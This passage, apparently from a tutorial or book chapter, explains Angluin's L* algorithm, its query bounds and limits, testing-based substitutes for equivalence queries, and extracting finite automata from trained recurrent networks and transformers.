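3. Build the DFA and submit it as an equivalence query. If the teacher confirms it, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the counterexample and all its prefixes as access strings, fill in the new cells, and go back to step 2.

### L* on the mod-3 language

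The first table has one access string and its two extensions.

| Prefix | Role | Ending λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | access | yes |
| 0 | extension | yes |
| 1 | extension | no |

No access string has the row "no", so the table isn't closed. The learner makes 1 an access string and adds its extensions, 10 and 11.

| Prefix | Role | Ending λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | access | yes |
| 1 | access | no |
| 0 | extension | yes |
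| 10 | extension | no |
| 11 | extension | no |

This table is closed, and it is consistent because its two access strings have different rows. It gives a DFA with two states:

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | λ | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

This DFA accepts exactly the strings without a 1. The shortest string it misclassifies is 111. If the teacher returns that counterexample, the learner adds 11 and 111 to its access strings, which already include λ and 1.

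| Prefix | Role | Ending λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | access | yes |
| 1 | access | no |
| 11 | access | no |
| 111 | access | yes |
| 0 | extension | yes |
| 10 | extension | no |
| 110 | extension | no |
| 1110 | extension | yes |
| 1111 | extension | no |

The prefixes 1 and 11 have the same row, but adding a 1 to each gives 11, which is not in the language, and 111, which is. The table is therefore inconsistent, and the learner adds the ending 1 as a column.

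| Prefix | Role | Ending λ | Ending 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | access | yes | no |
| 1 | access | no | no |
| 11 | access | no | yes |
| 111 | access | yes | no |
| 0 | extension | yes | no |
| 10 | extension | no | no |
| 110 | extension | no | yes |
| 1110 | extension | yes | no |
| 1111 | extension | no | no |

The table now has three distinct rows, and it is closed and consistent. The access strings λ and 111 share a row, so they stand for the same state. The new hypothesis is:

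| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | λ | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | no |
| 11 | 11 | λ | no |

This is the mod-3 machine, and the teacher confirms it. The learner asked about 14 different strings and made two equivalence queries. Exhaustive labelling required 63 strings and a known bound on the number of states.

### Why L* always finishes

When L* stops, its DFA is correct because the teacher has just confirmed it. The proof has to show that L* stops and that the DFA is the smallest one.

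By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, prefixes with different rows belong to different classes, so the table can never have more than n distinct rows. Adding columns can split rows that used to be equal but can't make different rows equal, so the number of distinct rows among the access strings never falls.

Each repair raises the number of distinct rows among the access strings by at least one. A closedness repair adds an access string whose row is new, and a consistency repair adds a column that distinguishes two access strings whose rows were identical.

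Every counterexample also increases the number of distinct rows. Suppose the learner added a counterexample w and its prefixes, and no new distinct row appeared, either immediately or through a repair. The hypothesis would then have the same states and transitions as before. But all the prefixes of w are now access strings, so the hypothesis would pass through their rows as it read w and end in the row of w. The cell for w under λ holds the teacher's answer, so the hypothesis would classify w correctly, which contradicts w being a counterexample.

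The number of distinct rows starts at one and can't exceed n, so at most n − 1 equivalence queries can fail, and L* makes at most n in total. The final DFA has at most n states, and no correct DFA has fewer than n, so it is the smallest.

The proof depends on DFAs having one state for each residual language. Fisman, in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, identifies this property as the source of difficulty in extending L* to more compact kinds of automata or to languages of infinite strings.

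### How many questions L* asks

Let k be the number of symbols in the alphabet and m the length of the longest counterexample. The table has at most n columns, because it starts with one and each consistency repair adds one. Closedness repairs add at most n − 1 access strings, and each of at most n − 1 counterexamples adds at most m. Together with λ, this makes at most n + m(n − 1) access strings. Each has k extensions, so the number of cells is at most

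n · (k + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)),

which grows roughly as kmn². For the mod-3 run the formula gives 81, and the learner needed only 14 because many cells refer to the same string. The running time is also polynomial in these quantities, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) recounts in its summary of Angluin's result.

The bound has to include m because the teacher chooses the counterexample and may choose a long one. A wrong hypothesis with fewer than n states disagrees with the target on some string shorter than 2n, so if the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample, the number of queries is polynomial in n and k alone.

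A less helpful teacher can make L* do unnecessary work. Suppose it answers the first mod-3 hypothesis with 111 followed by 997 zeros. L* adds a thousand prefixes as access strings, and the final table covers 3,005 different strings, although the first three symbols would have been enough.

### Rivest and Schapire's binary search

Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how to extract the useful part of a counterexample with very few queries. In their version of L*, every access string has a different row, so each one corresponds to its own state of the hypothesis.

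Let w be a counterexample of m symbols, and let q_i be the hypothesis's state after the first i of them. For each i, take the access string q_i and append the symbols of w that the hypothesis hasn't yet read. For the counterexample 111 and the two-state hypothesis, this gives four strings:

| Symbols read (i) | State q_i | Remaining symbols | Combined string | In the language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
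| 0 | λ | 111 | 111 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 111 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 | no |
| 3 | 1 | λ | 1 | no |

The first combined string is w, so its label is the correct one for w. The last is the access string of the state the hypothesis reaches after reading w, so its label is the one the hypothesis gives w. These two labels differ because w is a counterexample, so the label must change somewhere in between.

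In the example, it changes between i = 1 and i = 2. The hypothesis sends state 1 back to itself on a 1, which treats the prefixes 11 and 1 as equivalent. But the remaining symbol, 1, completes 11 and doesn't complete 1, so the learner adds 11 as an access string and 1 as an ending. It now has the same three distinct rows as in the run above, after asking about 11 different strings instead of 14.

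The learner can use binary search instead of checking every position. It asks about the string in the middle, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats. This takes about log₂ m queries, or ten for the counterexample with 997 zeros. Filling in the rest of the table takes at most 14 more, so the total is about two dozen, compared with 3,005 for the original L*.

The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove that the step always works. At the position where the label changes, the hypothesis has a transition from q_{i−1} to q_i on the symbol w_i, so the extension q_{i−1}w_i has the same row as q_i. Appending the remaining symbols gives the two strings different labels, so q_{i−1}w_i belongs to a class that the access strings don't yet cover. The same string may still be a counterexample after one such step. In the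 notes' example, the language of strings whose number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, the teacher returns bbb twice.

With at most n access strings and n endings, the table has at most n(kn + 1) cells. The searches add at most about n·log₂ m queries, so the total grows as kn² + n·log m. For the earlier classifier that needs 118 states, the learner makes fewer than 29,000 membership queries and at most 118 equivalence queries if no counterexample is longer than 64 symbols.

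In 1995, Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli proposed adding all the suffixes of the counterexample as columns instead of all its prefixes as rows, which makes consistency checks unnecessary (*Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads*, 2017). The binary search adds only one suffix, but it is easy to implement incorrectly. Isberner and Steffen write in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* (2014) that some people have even disputed the method's correctness.

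The search also leaves long strings in the table. In the example with 997 zeros, the new ending is a 1 followed by all the zeros, so every later query in that column has about a thousand symbols. Kruger and colleagues therefore also consider the total number of symbols in all queries, which grows as kmn² + mn·log m for the fastest algorithms. This measure is more realistic for a neural network, which takes longer to run on longer strings.

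### How few questions could be enough

Kruger and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better on the main term, kn². Their theorems concern Mealy machines, but they consider the lower bound easy to adapt to DFAs. If M is the number of membership-type queries and E the number of failed equivalence queries, then every algorithm has some worst case with n ≥ 3 states and k ≥ 2 symbols in which

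M + (⌈n/2⌉ − 1) · E ≥ (k − 1) · ⌊n/2⌋ · (⌈n/2⌉ − 1).

The right-hand side is about kn²/4, and the proof uses a family of machines whose transitions are hard to discover. The states form a line, and one symbol moves the machine along it. In the first half of the line, each of the other k − 1 symbols makes the machine jump to some state in the second half, and the learner has to find out which. Only one transition near the end of the line gives a distinctive output, so each query tests only one possible destination. A failed equivalence query reveals the destination of at most one jump.

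Every algorithm of this kind therefore needs many queries when the vocabulary is large. For n = 10 and k = 100,000, the right-hand side is about two million, and each failed equivalence query reduces the number of membership queries needed by at most four. The binary-search version of L* needs at most about ten million, so even a perfect algorithm could improve on it by at most a factor of five in the worst case. *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) develops a symbolic version of L* for alphabets whose symbols have a useful order, but a language model's tokens have no obvious such order.

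It is less clear whether the number of queries must depend on the length of the counterexamples. Kruger and colleagues show that it does for L#, an algorithm introduced in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021). L# keeps a tree of observed runs instead of a table and treats two states as different only once it has seen them respond differently. In Kruger and colleagues' construction, the teacher pads each counterexample with symbols that leave the machine's state unchanged, and L# uses about log(m/n) queries on each one to get past the padding. They also show that L# sometimes needs n − 1 failed equivalence queries. Whether another efficient algorithm could avoid the dependence on m is an open problem.

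### Why equivalence queries alone are not enough

A learner could do without membership queries by submitting every DFA in order of size until the teacher confirms one, but the number of DFAs grows exponentially with n. Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no strategy using only equivalence queries can identify every DFA with polynomially many queries of polynomial size. Her proof needs no unproven assumption, unlike the cryptographic results on random examples.

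In a toy case, the target language contains a single secret string of 20 bits, and the learner may propose only languages that contain a single 20-bit string. Whenever it proposes an incorrect {w}, the teacher can return w as the counterexample, which rules out only w, so the learner may need 2^20 − 1 queries. If the learner could propose the empty language, it would finish after one counterexample, because the teacher could return only the secret string. The empty language is the majority vote of all the candidates, since almost all of them reject any given string.

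Angluin built a family of languages whose majority vote needs a huge DFA. For a given number r, every string in these languages has r blocks, each made of two halves of r bits. Each language has one secret position for each block, and it contains the strings in which the two halves of every block agree at that block's secret position. There are r^r such languages. A DFA for any one of them needs only 3r² + 2 states, because it has to remember just one bit at a time.

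The proof uses two kinds of string. If the two halves of every block are identical, the string belongs to all the languages. If the halves of every block differ in more than a quarter of their positions, the string belongs to at most a (3/4)^r share of them.

Suppose the learner submits a DFA with s states. There are 2^r possible first halves of a block, so at least 2^r/s of them must lead to the same state. If s is polynomial in r and r is large, these are too many for every pair to differ in at most r/4 positions. Some pair of halves x and y therefore differs in more than r/4 positions but leads to the same state, so the DFA can't distinguish a block yx from a block xx. The same argument applies to every block, so a DFA that accepts every string whose blocks all have identical halves must also accept some string in which the two halves of every block differ in more than r/4 positions.

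This always gives the teacher an unhelpful counterexample. If the DFA rejects a string with identical halves, the teacher returns that string, which rules out no candidate because all of them contain it. Otherwise the teacher returns the badly mismatched string that the DFA accepts, which rules out at most a (3/4)^r share of the candidates. Angluin calls such a string an approximate fingerprint of the hypothesis, because very few candidates classify it as the hypothesis does.

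With r = 100, each target has a DFA of 30,002 states. Even if the learner may submit DFAs with up to three million states, each counterexample rules out less than one candidate in three trillion, so the learner needs more than three trillion equivalence queries to be sure of the answer.

Membership queries make the same family easy to learn if the learner knows how the family is constructed. The learner starts from the string of all 0s, which every language in the family contains, and changes one bit in the first half of one block. The target rejects the new string exactly when that bit is at the block's secret position. With r = 100, trying every position in every block takes 10,000 queries.

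Angluin points out that the theorem depends on the form of the hypotheses and doesn't imply that DFAs are hard to PAC-learn. Gavaldà's *On the Power of Equivalence Queries* (1994) proved the converse of Angluin's general theorem: any class without approximate fingerprints can be identified with polynomially many equivalence queries.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee for L* rests on four assumptions about the language and the teacher, and each enters the proof at a particular step.

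- **The language has finitely many classes.** Every failed equivalence query adds a distinct row, and only the limit of n rows forces the process to end. If the language is not regular, every DFA has a counterexample and L* never stops.
- **All the answers are true of one fixed language.** Only then do two different rows prove that two prefixes belong to different classes. Suppose the target is the mod-3 language but a network wrongly rejects 1101. In the last table above, the prefix 110 then gets the row of 1 instead of the row of 11, so the hypothesis has a wrong transition. The teacher must also answer every membership query. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) studies a teacher that can't.
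- **The teacher returns a counterexample whenever one exists.** Once the table is closed and consistent, L* has no other source of progress, and its only evidence that the final DFA is correct is the teacher's "yes". With the 118-state classifier, L* soon reaches the three-state mod-3 machine, and only a string of more than 40 symbols can show that this machine is wrong.
- **The number of states n is small enough for a polynomial cost to be affordable.** The proof bounds the number of queries but doesn't make it small. Any table that yields an n-state DFA has at least kn + 1 rows. This is over two million for the language of binary strings whose twentieth symbol from the end is a 1. For a three-state machine over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it is 300,001.

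Knowing something else about the target can replace the third assumption. Kruger and colleagues describe a version of L# that makes no equivalence queries if every pair of states can be separated by some ending of at most h symbols. It tries every continuation of h + 1 symbols from each state it has found, which takes at most n·k^(h+1) queries. In a collection of 46 models of real systems, such as network protocols and bank cards, h is 1 for half and at most 2 for more than two thirds. But for the 118-state classifier, only an ending of 40 symbols separates λ from 0, so the method would need over a hundred trillion queries.

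## Replacing the equivalence query by tests on the network

L* stops only when the teacher confirms that its automaton is correct. A trained classifier can answer every membership query, because it labels any string, but nobody can run it on infinitely many strings to check that it agrees with the automaton. A search for counterexamples can therefore cover only finitely many strings.

No finite number of runs can replace the teacher's "yes", because any finite set of labels also fits other regular languages, such as one that differs from the DFA's language on a single untested string.

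### The combination lock

Testing can take a long time even if the classifier's language has a small DFA. Suppose a classifier accepts only one string, a particular binary string of 40 symbols. The smallest DFA has 42 states, of which 41 record how many symbols have matched, from 0 to 40, and one is a dead state for strings that can no longer match. The first hypothesis of L* is the one-state machine that rejects everything. Testing this hypothesis may require running all 2^40 strings of 40 symbols, because any string left out could be the accepted one. That is about 1.1 trillion strings, which would take about 35 years at a thousand strings per second.

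Black-box machines go back to Edward Moore's 1956 paper on "gedanken-experiments", in which the experimenter can give a machine inputs and observe its outputs but can't open it. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, credit that paper with the basic framework for testing finite-state machines.

Choosing the query strings cleverly doesn't help. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proves this with an adversary who does not fix the combination in advance. The adversary lists all 2^40 candidates, answers "no" to every membership query and crosses the queried string off the list. The answers stay consistent with every remaining candidate. Each query removes at most one candidate, so a learner may need 2^40 − 1 queries to be sure of the combination.

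A true equivalence query about the machine that rejects everything would end the search at once, as with the earlier 20-bit secret string. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a perfect lock, but a developer could plant one, for example as a backdoor that lets one secret message through a spam filter.

### Conformance tests under a bound on the states

A finite set of tests can determine whether a black box matches a given automaton if the tester knows a limit on the black box's number of states. Engineers have long used this fact to check whether a chip or a communication protocol matches its design, a task known as conformance testing. They trust the design and test the product for faults, whereas in automata extraction the network is the reference and the tests are used to find mistakes in the extracted DFA.

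The test needs an access string for each state of the DFA and a set of separating endings that together distinguish every pair of states. For the mod-3 machine, the access strings are λ, 1 and 11, and the endings λ and 1 are enough. The tester extends each access string by each symbol, attaches each ending, and runs the network on the resulting strings. For instance, to check where a 0 leads from state q1, the tester runs 10 and 101. A network that moved to q0 would accept 10, and one that moved to q2 would accept 101.

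For mod-3 this gives 11 different strings, the same ones the learner queries to fill in its table in Rivest and Schapire's version of L*. So if the network's language has at most as many states as the hypothesis, the table already proves the hypothesis correct. New tests are necessary only because the network may have more states than the hypothesis.

Suppose the hypothesis has n states and the smallest DFA for the network's language, call it B, has at most n + k. The tester now inserts up to k + 1 arbitrary symbols between the access string and the ending. If the network passes all these tests, B and the hypothesis accept the same language:

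1. The n access strings lead to n different states of B, because the separating endings give them different answers there too.
2. The separating endings therefore sort the states of B into at least n groups. B has at most n + k states, so by the splitting argument from the Myhill–Nerode section, allowing up to k arbitrary symbols before each ending is enough to separate all of them.
3. Take an access string x and a symbol a, and let y be the access string of the state to which the hypothesis moves on xa. The hypothesis gives xa and y the same answer on every ending. The network passed the tests, so B also gives them the same answers on all the endings from step 2, and xa and y lead to the same state of B.
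4. B therefore moves among these n states exactly as the hypothesis does, and it accepts in the same ones.

M. P. Vasilevskii proved bounds on the length of such tests in 1973, but his upper bound showed only that short tests exist. T. S. Chow published a method for constructing them in 1978. According to Lee and Yannakakis, the total length of the tests without extra states grows at most as sn³ for a machine with n states and s input symbols, and some machines require tests of that order.

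With extra states, the number of tests grows exponentially in k, because the inserted symbols can be anything. These are the numbers for the mod-3 machine over two symbols:

| Extra states allowed (k) | Different strings to test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 1 | 23 |
| 5 | 383 |
| 10 | 12,287 |
| 20 | 12.6 million |
| 115 | 5 × 10^35 |

The last row gives the guarantee a tester would need for the earlier 118-state classifier. The tests would already distinguish it from the mod-3 machine at k = 37, when they first reach 41 symbols, but that still takes about 1.6 trillion strings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a three-state machine with two separating endings needs about 600,000 tests for k = 0 and 60 billion for k = 1.

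No method can avoid the exponential growth. An automaton that accepts only one binary string of length k − 1 has k + 1 states, which is k more than the one-state automaton that rejects everything. If a test set is guaranteed to detect every error in this one-state hypothesis when the target has up to k extra states, it must therefore contain all 2^(k−1) binary strings of length k − 1.

The guarantee also depends on where the bound on the number of states comes from. Lee and Yannakakis adopt the usual assumption that faults add no states, so a faulty product can only give a wrong output or move to a wrong state. This is plausible for a circuit built from a known design. A trained network is not built from the automaton that a learner later extracts, and the email-address network from the first section apparently needed far more states than its task requires. The finite precision of a recurrent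 network's weights and state vector implies a bound, but an astronomically large one.

Their other assumptions are easier to meet. The black box must not change during the test, which holds for fixed weights but perhaps not for a hosted model. It must also reset reliably between tests, which a classifier that reads each string from scratch does automatically.

A common compromise keeps the access strings and separating endings but draws the symbols between them at random. These tests start from every state of the hypothesis, including states that purely random strings rarely visit. Passing them no longer proves equivalence, even if the bound on the number of states is correct.

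### Random sampling

Angluin proposed random testing as a practical substitute for equivalence queries when the teacher is a human expert, who can label examples but can't reliably judge a whole hypothesis. The learner draws strings independently from a distribution D and compares the hypothesis with the teacher's label on each. The first string on which they disagree serves as the counterexample. If there is none, the learner accepts the hypothesis and stops.

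The number of strings follows from a short calculation. Call a hypothesis bad if it disagrees with the network on a random string from D with probability greater than ε. As in the PAC calculation, a bad hypothesis survives q independent strings with probability at most e^(−εq). The learner may check many hypotheses before it stops, and each check is another opportunity to accept a bad one. It therefore allows a failure probability of δ/2 at the first check, δ/4 at the next, and δ/2^i at the i-th. These add up to at most δ, however many checks there are. Setting e^(−εq) equal to δ/2^i gives the sample size for the i-th check:

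q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

For ε = δ = 0.01, the first check uses 100 × (4.605 + 0.693), or 530 strings. Each later check needs about 69 more than the one before, so the second uses 600 and the tenth 1,154. A target with 118 states may require 118 checks. The last would use 8,640 strings, and the 118 checks together about 541,000. Allowing a failure probability of δ/(i(i + 1)) at the i-th check also keeps the sum of these probabilities within δ, and it reduces the total to about 144,000 strings.

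With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draws, the learner does not return an automaton whose error under D exceeds ε. Like the earlier PAC bound, this guarantee doesn't require the network's language to be regular, but it also doesn't imply that the learner will ever return anything. The bound assumes that the learner draws new strings after fixing each hypothesis, so it doesn't apply if the learner reuses strings that have already shaped the automaton.

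The guarantee does not ensure that the automaton is right about any particular string. An automaton with an error of 1% may be wrong about the empty string if D gives that string a probability of 1%. The 99% confidence describes how often the whole procedure avoids returning a bad automaton, not how likely a particular accepted automaton is to be good.

The combination lock, like the language of twenty 1s in a row, becomes easy under this standard, because the machine that rejects everything is almost never wrong on uniformly random strings. Angluin shows that even if D is unknown and the learner must name a combination, the number of random strings needed grows only linearly with the combination's length. Either the combination is common enough under D to appear in the sample, or it is so rare that missing it adds little error.

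### What the distribution hides

On the 118-state classifier, L* soon proposes the three-state mod-3 machine, whose error depends on how often D generates strings of more than 40 symbols. Suppose D generates a string one random bit at a time and stops before each bit with a fixed probability.

| Stopping probability | Average length | Error of the three-state machine | Chance that it passes 600 tests |
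|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 4 | 0.004% | 98% |
| 1/10 | 9 | 0.4% | 7% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 15% | practically zero |

Every row has the same classifier and the same proposed three-state automaton. The learner accepts this automaton when the test strings are short, but when they are long it finds a counterexample and begins to build the much larger machine. Both outcomes are consistent with the guarantee. In the middle row, the three-state automaton's error is within the 1% tolerance, but the test usually rejects it because 600 strings are likely to include an error that occurs once in 225.

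A smaller ε makes it possible to detect rarer errors. With ε at one in a million and δ at 1%, the first check takes about 5.3 million strings, which is feasible for a small network. But uniformly random strings can miss whole parts of a structured language. One example is balanced parentheses over an alphabet of 26 letters and the two brackets, where only the brackets have to match. The shortest string with two nested pairs, (()), is one of 614,656 strings of four symbols, so a thousand random strings of that length have about a 0.16% chance of including it. Longer strings offer more ways to nest, but most of them also contain an unmatched bracket.

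A better choice of D might be the distribution of strings the network will receive in use. The error bound then applies to how often the automaton will mispredict the network in practice, as long as the inputs keep coming from that distribution. Someone who writes inputs to get past an email filter isn't drawing from D, so the bound doesn't apply to the automaton's predictions on those inputs.

### Searching through the network's states

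In 2018, Weiss and colleagues tried to find counterexamples more efficiently with the state vectors of a recurrent network. Their method divides the space of vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a rough automaton. It starts with a single region. It then explores from the network's initial state, one symbol at a time, and follows the L* hypothesis along the same strings.

If the network and the hypothesis label a visited string differently, that string is a counterexample. A conflict also arises when two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. The hypothesis accepts some ending from one of those states and rejects it from the other, so the method appends that ending to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the network and the hypothesis label either extended string differently, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise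 the network also distinguishes the two original strings, so the region was too coarse, and the method splits it and starts exploring again.

Every counterexample it returns is genuine, because the network has labelled the string. But it can accept a wrong hypothesis, because the rough automaton and the hypothesis can agree with each other while both differ from the network. In one experiment the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues forced the first split to create many regions.

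They trained two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, on balanced parentheses until the networks made no errors on about 44,600 training strings, then compared the method with random sampling on both. Each extraction had 400 seconds, and the random sampler tried up to 1,000 strings of each length.

| Network | Search | Agreement with the network on its training strings | Nesting depth reached |
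|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | State-guided | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | State-guided | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random | 94.19% | 3 |

On the GRU, the guided search returned ten counterexamples, most of which added one level of nesting. The random sampler found two, and took 32.6 seconds to find the second. One of the guided search's counterexamples had unbalanced parentheses, and the network accepted it despite the network's perfect training score.

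The email-address network, which had a perfect test score, gave a similar result. The guided search found seven counterexamples to successive hypotheses, each within about eight seconds. Three, including 2hs.net, were invalid addresses that the network accepted. The network classified the other four correctly, but the hypotheses did not. In 400 seconds, the random sampler found no counterexample other than a valid address that the researchers had supplied at the start.

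Random sampling did well on easier targets. Like the guided search, it recovered all seven Tomita languages, but it took about ten seconds for each, compared with less than one for the guided search. So access to the network's internal states helped mainly with languages whose informative strings are rare under uniform sampling. A more suitable sampling distribution could have supplied some of those strings without that access. The guided search also relied on a single running state vector. Transformers do not have one, and a user of a hosted model could not see it if they did.

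### Black-box extraction in practice

Also in 2018, Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine used random sampling alone, so their method applies to any network architecture. Their bounded L* adds limits on the number of states and on the length of the strings in membership queries. If a run ends because the hypothesis passed a random check, Angluin's guarantee applies. If the run hits a limit first, the last hypothesis has failed its check and the guarantee does not apply. The learner can still estimate that hypothesis's error from how often it disagrees with the network on a fresh random sample.

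The 2023 TAYSIR competition asked participants to extract simple models from trained recurrent networks and transformers. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning entry, which treated every network as a black box and answered equivalence queries by testing. In the track for classifiers, five of the eleven networks behaved like finite automata with two to nine states.

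The strength of the tests affected even these small automata. For one network, an eight-state automaton had 100% accuracy, but stronger tests led to one with ten states. The two extra states describe network behavior that didn't affect the accuracy score. For another network, an 18-state automaton disagreed with it on only 0.0002% of the competition's hidden validation strings, but stronger tests found many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the developers trained this network on a regular language that it doesn't follow on all strings.

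At an error rate of 0.0002%, a random check of 530 such strings would find a disagreement only about once in a thousand attempts. Stopping at 18 states is therefore reasonable for someone who wants a readable summary of the network's typical behaviour. Finding the network's mistakes requires the stronger tests, and the automaton that accounts for those mistakes may be too large to read.

The trade-off was clearer on another network, where a 200-state automaton had an error rate of 0.12% and one with 7,708 states reduced it only to 0.075%. The larger automaton agreed with the network on every string in the organisers' released validation set, which the team had used as tests during learning. It still made errors on the hidden set, which shows why a guarantee has to come from strings not used in learning.

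The choice of learner also matters when testing is imperfect. Muškardin and colleagues used both L* and the Kearns–Vazirani algorithm, which needs about one round of testing per state. L* usually needs fewer rounds and depends less on the tests, because its larger table uncovers more states through membership queries. The Kearns–Vazirani algorithm is easier to stop early at a chosen size. The team used it for three networks that did not behave regularly, with limits of 200 to 1,500 rounds, and obtained error rates of 0.007% to 0.014%.

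The competition's other track asked for models of networks that output a number between 0 and 1. The team sorted the outputs observed on the validation strings, divided them into 10 to 200 intervals, and learned an automaton whose states each output one interval. The automata had between 55 and 1,412 states and a mean squared error below one in a million. With more intervals, predictions are finer but learning takes more computation.

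All these methods assume a finite alphabet. *Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends extraction to sequences of numbers, such as daily prices. No DFA can read such sequences directly, because each of the infinitely many numbers would be a separate symbol. A register automaton has finitely many states and a few registers, each of which can store a number to compare with the current one. One register is enough to recognise strictly increasing sequences, since it only has to store the previous number.

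Their check tolerates some disagreements, whereas Angluin's rejects a hypothesis at the first one. It draws m = ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) sequences, rounded up, and accepts the automaton if it agrees with the network on at least a share p of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to stray from its true value, an automaton whose true agreement is below p − γ passes with probability at most δ. For γ = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 600 sequences. The experiments used 738, the size required by the two-sided version of the inequality. With p = 0.9, an automaton may disagree on up to 60 of the 600 sequences, and acceptance supports a true agreement of at least 85%.

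The theorem covers only one check. A learner that submits twenty automata in turn, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, has no useful overall guarantee. It has to divide δ among the checks, as Angluin's rule does.

Hong and colleagues also use the automaton to look for more counterexamples. For each sampled sequence on which the automaton and the network agree, an algorithm searches for a slightly altered sequence that changes the automaton's answer. If the network's answer also changes, the network is sensitive to small changes at that point. Otherwise, the altered sequence is a counterexample and goes back to the learner. The search tests places where the automaton changes its answer, which random sequences might miss.

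If no such change occurs in 600 sequences, then with 95% confidence, the two agree but the automaton is unstable on at most 0.5% of sequences. This bounds only the automaton's instability. The network could still change its answer on an altered sequence where the automaton does not, because the agreement bound applies to sequences drawn from D, and the altered ones may be rare under D.

Hong and colleagues tested 18 languages, seven of them versions of the Tomita languages. The transformers failed to learn the two that require counting modulo 2 or 3, while the LSTMs learned both. An L*-style learner recovered most of the languages from their true definitions in seconds, but timed out after 30 minutes on the three most complex price patterns. Learning from the trained networks was harder. Across all combinations of language, network and measure of change, the learner certified robustness in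 19 cases, found sensitive points in 73 and was inconclusive in 52.

One of the inconclusive languages contains the sequences with exactly three peaks. Both networks classified test sequences with at least 99% accuracy, but the learner also queried them on sequences unlike the training data. Their outputs on those sequences did not fit a register automaton, and the hypothesis kept growing.

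## Open weights: the size of the exact automaton and the cost of checking it

L* and the tests on its hypotheses use the network only to label strings. Access to the weights may not overcome their limits, because the exact automaton may still be too large to write down, or checking a proposed automaton against the network may still be computationally infeasible.

A recurrent network stored in a fixed number format always has an exact DFA. If the network has D units of k bits each, its state vector has kD bits, and the next vector depends only on the current vector and the next symbol. Each possible vector can therefore be one DFA state, which gives at most 2^(kD) states, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*. For 64 units of 16 bits, the bound is 2^1024, or about 1.8 × 10^308.

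The language of such a network is always regular, as the learning theorems require. The smallest DFA may have far fewer states than the upper bound, since two bits are enough to track a remainder modulo 3. An algorithm could start from the initial vector, list every vector reachable by some string, and merge the equivalent ones. This works only if few vectors are reachable.

### A small memory and a large automaton

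Some small networks do reach the ceiling. A DFA needs 2^m states to recognise the binary strings whose m-th symbol from the end is a 1, but a recurrent network can do so with only m one-bit units. At every step, the first unit stores the new symbol and each other unit copies the previous value of the unit before it. The network accepts if the last unit holds a 1.

For m = 64, the DFA has about 1.8 × 10^19 states. L*'s final table would have more than 3.7 × 10^19 rows, and filling it would take over a thousand years at a billion membership queries per second. Angluin's bound is polynomial in the number of states n, but here n grows exponentially with the number of units.

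With open weights, a person can see the symbols moving from unit to unit and describe the language in a sentence. They could also write down an automaton that reads strings from right to left, which needs only 66 states. But access to the weights cannot shrink the ordinary DFA, because its size depends only on the language.

### Which regular languages a transformer can recognise

The 2^(kD) argument doesn't apply to a transformer, because it keeps one vector for every symbol it has read. Theorists have instead analysed simplified transformers, most often with hard attention. Each position starts with a vector that depends on its symbol. With hard attention, a layer scores every earlier position, selects the one with the highest score, and combines its vector with the current position's. A fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the leftmost or the rightmost position. Other layers do simple arithmetic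 at each position separately, and the transformer accepts the string if a weighted sum of the numbers at the last position is positive. Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average of the vectors at all the positions instead of selecting one.

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies this model with no information about positions beyond their order. A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement, but without the repetition operator *. Equivalently, reading the same string repeatedly never makes the language's smallest DFA cycle through two or more states, counting only the state after each full reading. For example, (ab)* is star-free, but (aa)* is not, because each a switches its DFA between two states. The mod-3 language is not star-free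 either, because repeated 1s take its DFA through all three states.

Hard attention fails on mod-3 even for strings made up only of 1s. All positions start with the same vector. In the first attention layer, the first position has nothing before it, while every later position selects a copy of the same vector, so the vectors remain equal from the second position on. After the second layer they are equal from the third position on, and so forth. A transformer with 12 attention layers therefore either accepts every string of 13 or more 1s or rejects them all. If it accepts them all, it is wrong for two thirds of the lengths, and if it rejects them all, for one third.

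The longer the strings on which a transformer of this kind gets mod-3 right, the larger its exact automaton has to be. Suppose the transformer has enough layers to be right about every string of up to 40 1s. Its language is star-free, so repeated 1s must eventually bring its DFA to a state where it stays. That can't happen before the 40th 1, because the transformer accepts 39 of them and rejects 40. The DFA therefore has at least 41 states, although the intended language needs only three.

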